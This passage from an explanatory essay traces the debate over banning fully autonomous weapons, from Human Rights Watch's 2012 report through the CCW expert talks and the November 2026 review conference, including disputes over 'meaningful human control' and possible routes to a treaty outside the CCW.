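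Anderson and Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia, took the opposing moral view in The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, writing that it would be "morally wrong" not to seek whatever reductions in harm automation could bring. Test data can't resolve this disagreement, which is about whether the way a decision is made matters apart from its results. But data could overturn the premises about distinction and proportionality and weaken the claim that machines without compassion would treat civilians worse.

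### Why the ban had to come first

Human Rights Watch's last premise was that a technology is difficult to stop after large investments, especially when a country's rivals are deploying it. The organization also feared that armed forces would use the machines before the technology was ready and correct its faults only after civilians had died.

The estimate that fully autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away gave governments a reason to act while they could still prevent the weapons. Governments would have little reason to negotiate if the weapons were a century away, and a ban would mean disarmament if armies already depended on them. Critics of the ban largely accepted the estimate. Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*, thought the technology likely to be possible "a few decades from now", and already possible in some very limited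 forms.

That qualification creates a problem for the ban. Anderson and Waxman predicted in another article, whose abstract appears in Wittes (2012), *Readings*, that the machines would arrive "incrementally, one small step at a time". If they were right, there may never be an obvious last moment before the weapons exist, and the Harpy suggests that by some definitions they already existed before 2012. Anderson and Waxman (2013), in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, therefore proposed that codes of conduct develop gradually alongside the technology. Human Rights Watch thought that non-binding standards would fail under the pressure of war and that even binding limits would lead to endless disputes, such as over what counts as a populated area.

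Schmitt called a ban premature because nobody yet knew what the weapons could do, and warned that it might deprive commanders of a way to spare civilians. Human Rights Watch invoked the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. That principle doesn't clearly favour either side if the weapons might also save civilians. The better argument for acting early is that governments could relax a treaty that proved too strict more easily than they could recover weapons that had already spread.

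The report's definition of fully autonomous weapons includes machines whether or not they can obey the law, so the forecast could come true on schedule even if the legal case for the ban failed.

### The precedent of blinding lasers

In 1995, CCW states adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed at least partly to cause permanent blindness. No army had deployed them, although a Chinese company had put one on the market. Experts at earlier Red Cross meetings had not agreed that the weapons broke the core rules of war. Human Rights Watch concluded that a shared "visceral reaction" had been the deciding factor. It saw the protocol as a precedent for banning a weapon in advance and for relying on the Martens clause.

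The protocol shows that governments can act before deployment, but three differences limit the comparison. First, governments gave up little in 1995, as Schmitt noted, because lasers that dazzle temporarily can generally do the same military job. Autonomy's advantages are harder to replace, including the ability to keep attacking when jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot. Second, the protocol covers a narrow type of weapon with a recognisable injury, whereas autonomy is a function that software can add to many kinds of weapon, and an autonomous strike can look exactly like a manual one. Third, the protocol prohibits only use and transfer. Human Rights Watch and the clinic also wanted to prohibit development and production, which would require governments to restrict research that has many other uses.

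## The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the Geneva talks, 2013 to 2026

In April 2013, five months after *Losing Humanity* came out, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition, which adopted the report's demand for a pre-emptive ban. In May, Christof Heyns asked governments to declare national moratoria on the weapons and called for an independent panel to study them. In November, 117 parties to the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in May 2014.

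The campaign brought fully autonomous weapons before a UN treaty body within a year of the report, but thirteen years later the treaty's parties had still not agreed to negotiate a ban.

### From expert meetings to a mandate

The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years. The fifth, in 2016, created the GGE to continue the work. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and any party can take part.

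In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles from the group. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They are not binding and do not specify how much control a person must have over an attack.

Campaigners hoped the next review conference, in December 2021, would open negotiations on a treaty, but the parties agreed only to continue their discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). Kahn's *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (2021) listed the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the governments that blocked negotiations.

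In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE a more concrete mandate, which was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments for and against a treaty could work on the same text.

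### From one ban to two tiers

By then most advocates of a treaty had stopped asking for a single ban on all autonomous weapons and favoured a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some and regulate the rest. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, summarised Human Rights Watch's 2025 proposal as prohibiting weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and regulating other autonomous systems. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also wanted to prohibit systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

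The wider definitions that came into use after 2012 make a single ban much harder to defend. A ban on everything they cover could include Phalanx and the Harpy, and few navies would give up their missile defences. A two-tier treaty would let navies keep Phalanx under conditions on its use and would outlaw autonomous drones that target people.

Much then depends on "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Most proposals would require the people who launch a weapon to understand it well enough to foresee what it will do, and to limit what it can attack, where and for how long. Many would also require that someone be able to intervene, but the phrase does not usually mean that a person must approve every shot. A Harpy crew might still be able to use its weapon under such rules, but perhaps for one hour over a known air defence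 site instead of nine hours over a whole region.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", from Directive 3000.09. Commanders can exercise this judgment when they decide to deploy a weapon, without supervising each attack. SIPRI reported that in 2025 the GGE gave particular attention to a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment".

The argument over wording reflects a disagreement about what control is for. If its purpose is to make sure that attacks are lawful, people will need less of it as machines get better at following the law. But Heyns raised the possibility that a person ought to make the decision to kill however well the machine performs, in which case human control would still be needed as machines improve. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warned that the GGE's growing focus on legal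 compliance risked downplaying the broader importance of human control.

### The consensus rule and the September report

Consensus in the CCW means in practice that no party formally objects, so any one party can block a decision that all the others want. The rule makes military powers more willing to take part, because nobody can outvote them, and a restriction they have accepted is more likely to change what their armed forces do. But the rule also gives a reluctant government great bargaining power in the last hours of a negotiation, when the other delegations have spent years on a text and will accept deletions to avoid ending without an agreement.

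The GGE met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on a draft, which its chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. In August 2026 the ICRC commended the draft for capturing much of what was discussed. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, in a session that ran into the early hours of 5 September.

In den Bosch presented the report to the CCW's parties the following week, at a meeting recorded in an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Besides defining an autonomous weapon, the report affirms that international humanitarian law applies and requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with it. It also includes measures on responsibility, accountability and reducing risks over a weapon's life. Italy's delegate noted that people can exercise the control and judgement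 "directly or indirectly". "Indirectly" could include a commander who sets a weapon's parameters and takes no further part.

Critics objected mainly to what delegations had removed. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentioned the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or the need for systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also referred only to international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts had covered all international law, including human rights law, which governs the police.

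The *Washington Post* described the closed session from documents and three people familiar with it. According to a Ukrainian summary of its story, InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), American and Russian officials proposed changes for about 15 hours, which one of the newspaper's sources called death by a thousand paper cuts. Each of the two delegations had around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as the others, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

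According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relayed the same story, the two governments also forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Human Rights Watch did not list this deletion, but it may have been the most important. If the rule had applied to every strike, it would have put a human back in the loop and come close to the ban that campaigners had sought in 2013. A general duty of control and judgement is much weaker, because governments can claim to meet it in many ways.

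Delegates disagreed about how much of the two-tier approach had survived in the report. France and Spain said the report followed it, Brazil said delegations had diluted the language on prohibitions, and Cuba said the text had lost the approach, among other things. Most of the critics still wanted to build on the report. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but it called for negotiations based on what was left. By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the treaty's members.

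### What the main governments wanted

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control helped ensure compliance with the law but wanted each state to decide the form of that control. It also said that the CCW was the best place for the subject, that moving it elsewhere would be counterproductive, and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion.

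The United States gave its position in most detail in a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards quoted. It proposed five more years of work in the expert group on a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments could adopt and update such rules faster than a treaty, and would avoid creating a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified one. It also argued that nobody had established that autonomous weapons were inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy could reduce the risks to civilians. These last two points closely follow Schmitt's objections of 2013. The argument about speed is reasonable in principle, but the proposed five years of work weakens it.

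The United States had also become more hostile to international discussion of military AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that it voted against a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2025, after supporting a similar one the year before. It appears more willing to make informal commitments. In November 2026, Voice of America reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the American and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from their talks included this.

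Britain, France and Germany took positions in between. France was willing to have the GGE negotiate an instrument, but recognised that others disagreed and offered to work on any mandate that could win consensus. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" but did not specify whether it should be binding. The United Kingdom asked for a new mandate that built on the report and could win broad support. All three considered it important to keep the talks in the CCW, which in practice meant accepting the limits set by the United States and Russia.

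### Five days in November

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed beforehand that it launch negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for action, and the UN and the Red Cross had renewed their appeal for binding rules in August, as reported in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

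*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account relies on talk in the corridors. He reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and that a clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The proposal's wording changed during the week.

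| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | To negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
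| Saturday, about 2:00 | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters of a treaty had given up on making it binding before the last two rows, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. Russia then reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Løvold heard that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

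The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed part of this account. He told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He also said that the next two years should clarify which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate. His description of the task therefore keeps the two tiers, although the explicit reference to prohibitions and restrictions is gone.

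### An achievement or a failure

ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" that did not set out a clear path to a binding instrument. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that governments had put off the problem for two more years.

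The wording offers some support for Nakamitsu's reading. The GGE's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one is to produce the instrument itself by 2028. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty either. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly used the same verb when it set up a committee to write a convention on cybercrime, which states adopted five years later.

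But the cybercrime committee knew it was writing a convention, while the CCW's parties have agreed only on "an instrument" and have postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding. Any one of them can still block its contents, legal force or adoption. If the aim is a ban, the campaign's verdict is closer to the truth, because the states that opposed binding rules in 2021 have given up almost nothing.

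Løvold went further and concluded that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought". That is fair for Russia, which wanted further discussion and a veto. But the United States had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding instrument, and the outcome gave it two years and left open whether the instrument would be binding. In his account of the final hours, Løvold also names only Russia as refusing the wording.

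### Majorities without a treaty

The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so a few governments cannot block a resolution there. In its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025 and 163 did so in 2026. These votes show how isolated the opponents are, but they overstate support for a treaty, because a government can vote for a non-binding resolution without promising to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, but only 76 had said by September that they were ready to start negotiating.

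Campaigners see one way around the veto within the CCW. Under Article 8, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks every party for its view. If a majority agrees, at least 65 parties, the Secretary-General must call a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough. It is less clear that the conference could adopt a protocol over a state's objection, because Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

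The other route is a treaty outside the CCW. Canada led talks that produced a ban on antipersonnel mines in 1997, and Norway led talks that produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008, in both cases after CCW talks had failed to deliver one. The willing states could agree on stronger rules because no opponent had a veto, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

Supporters argue that a treaty can influence governments that stay outside it. The United States never joined the ban on antipersonnel mines, but it barely used them for three decades. In 2024, however, it decided to supply them to Ukraine, and several European countries have recently withdrawn from the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would come under at least as much strain, because these weapons can resist jamming, which matters a great deal in the kind of war these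 countries fear.

Several governments that are open to binding rules also hesitate to leave the CCW. South Africa called for a negotiating mandate in September but warned against moving the subject elsewhere. Singapore doubted that a binding instrument would be effective without the states that have the most advanced weapons. Stop Killer Robots cares less about the choice of forum than about starting negotiations. Løvold concluded after the November conference that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it outside the CCW.
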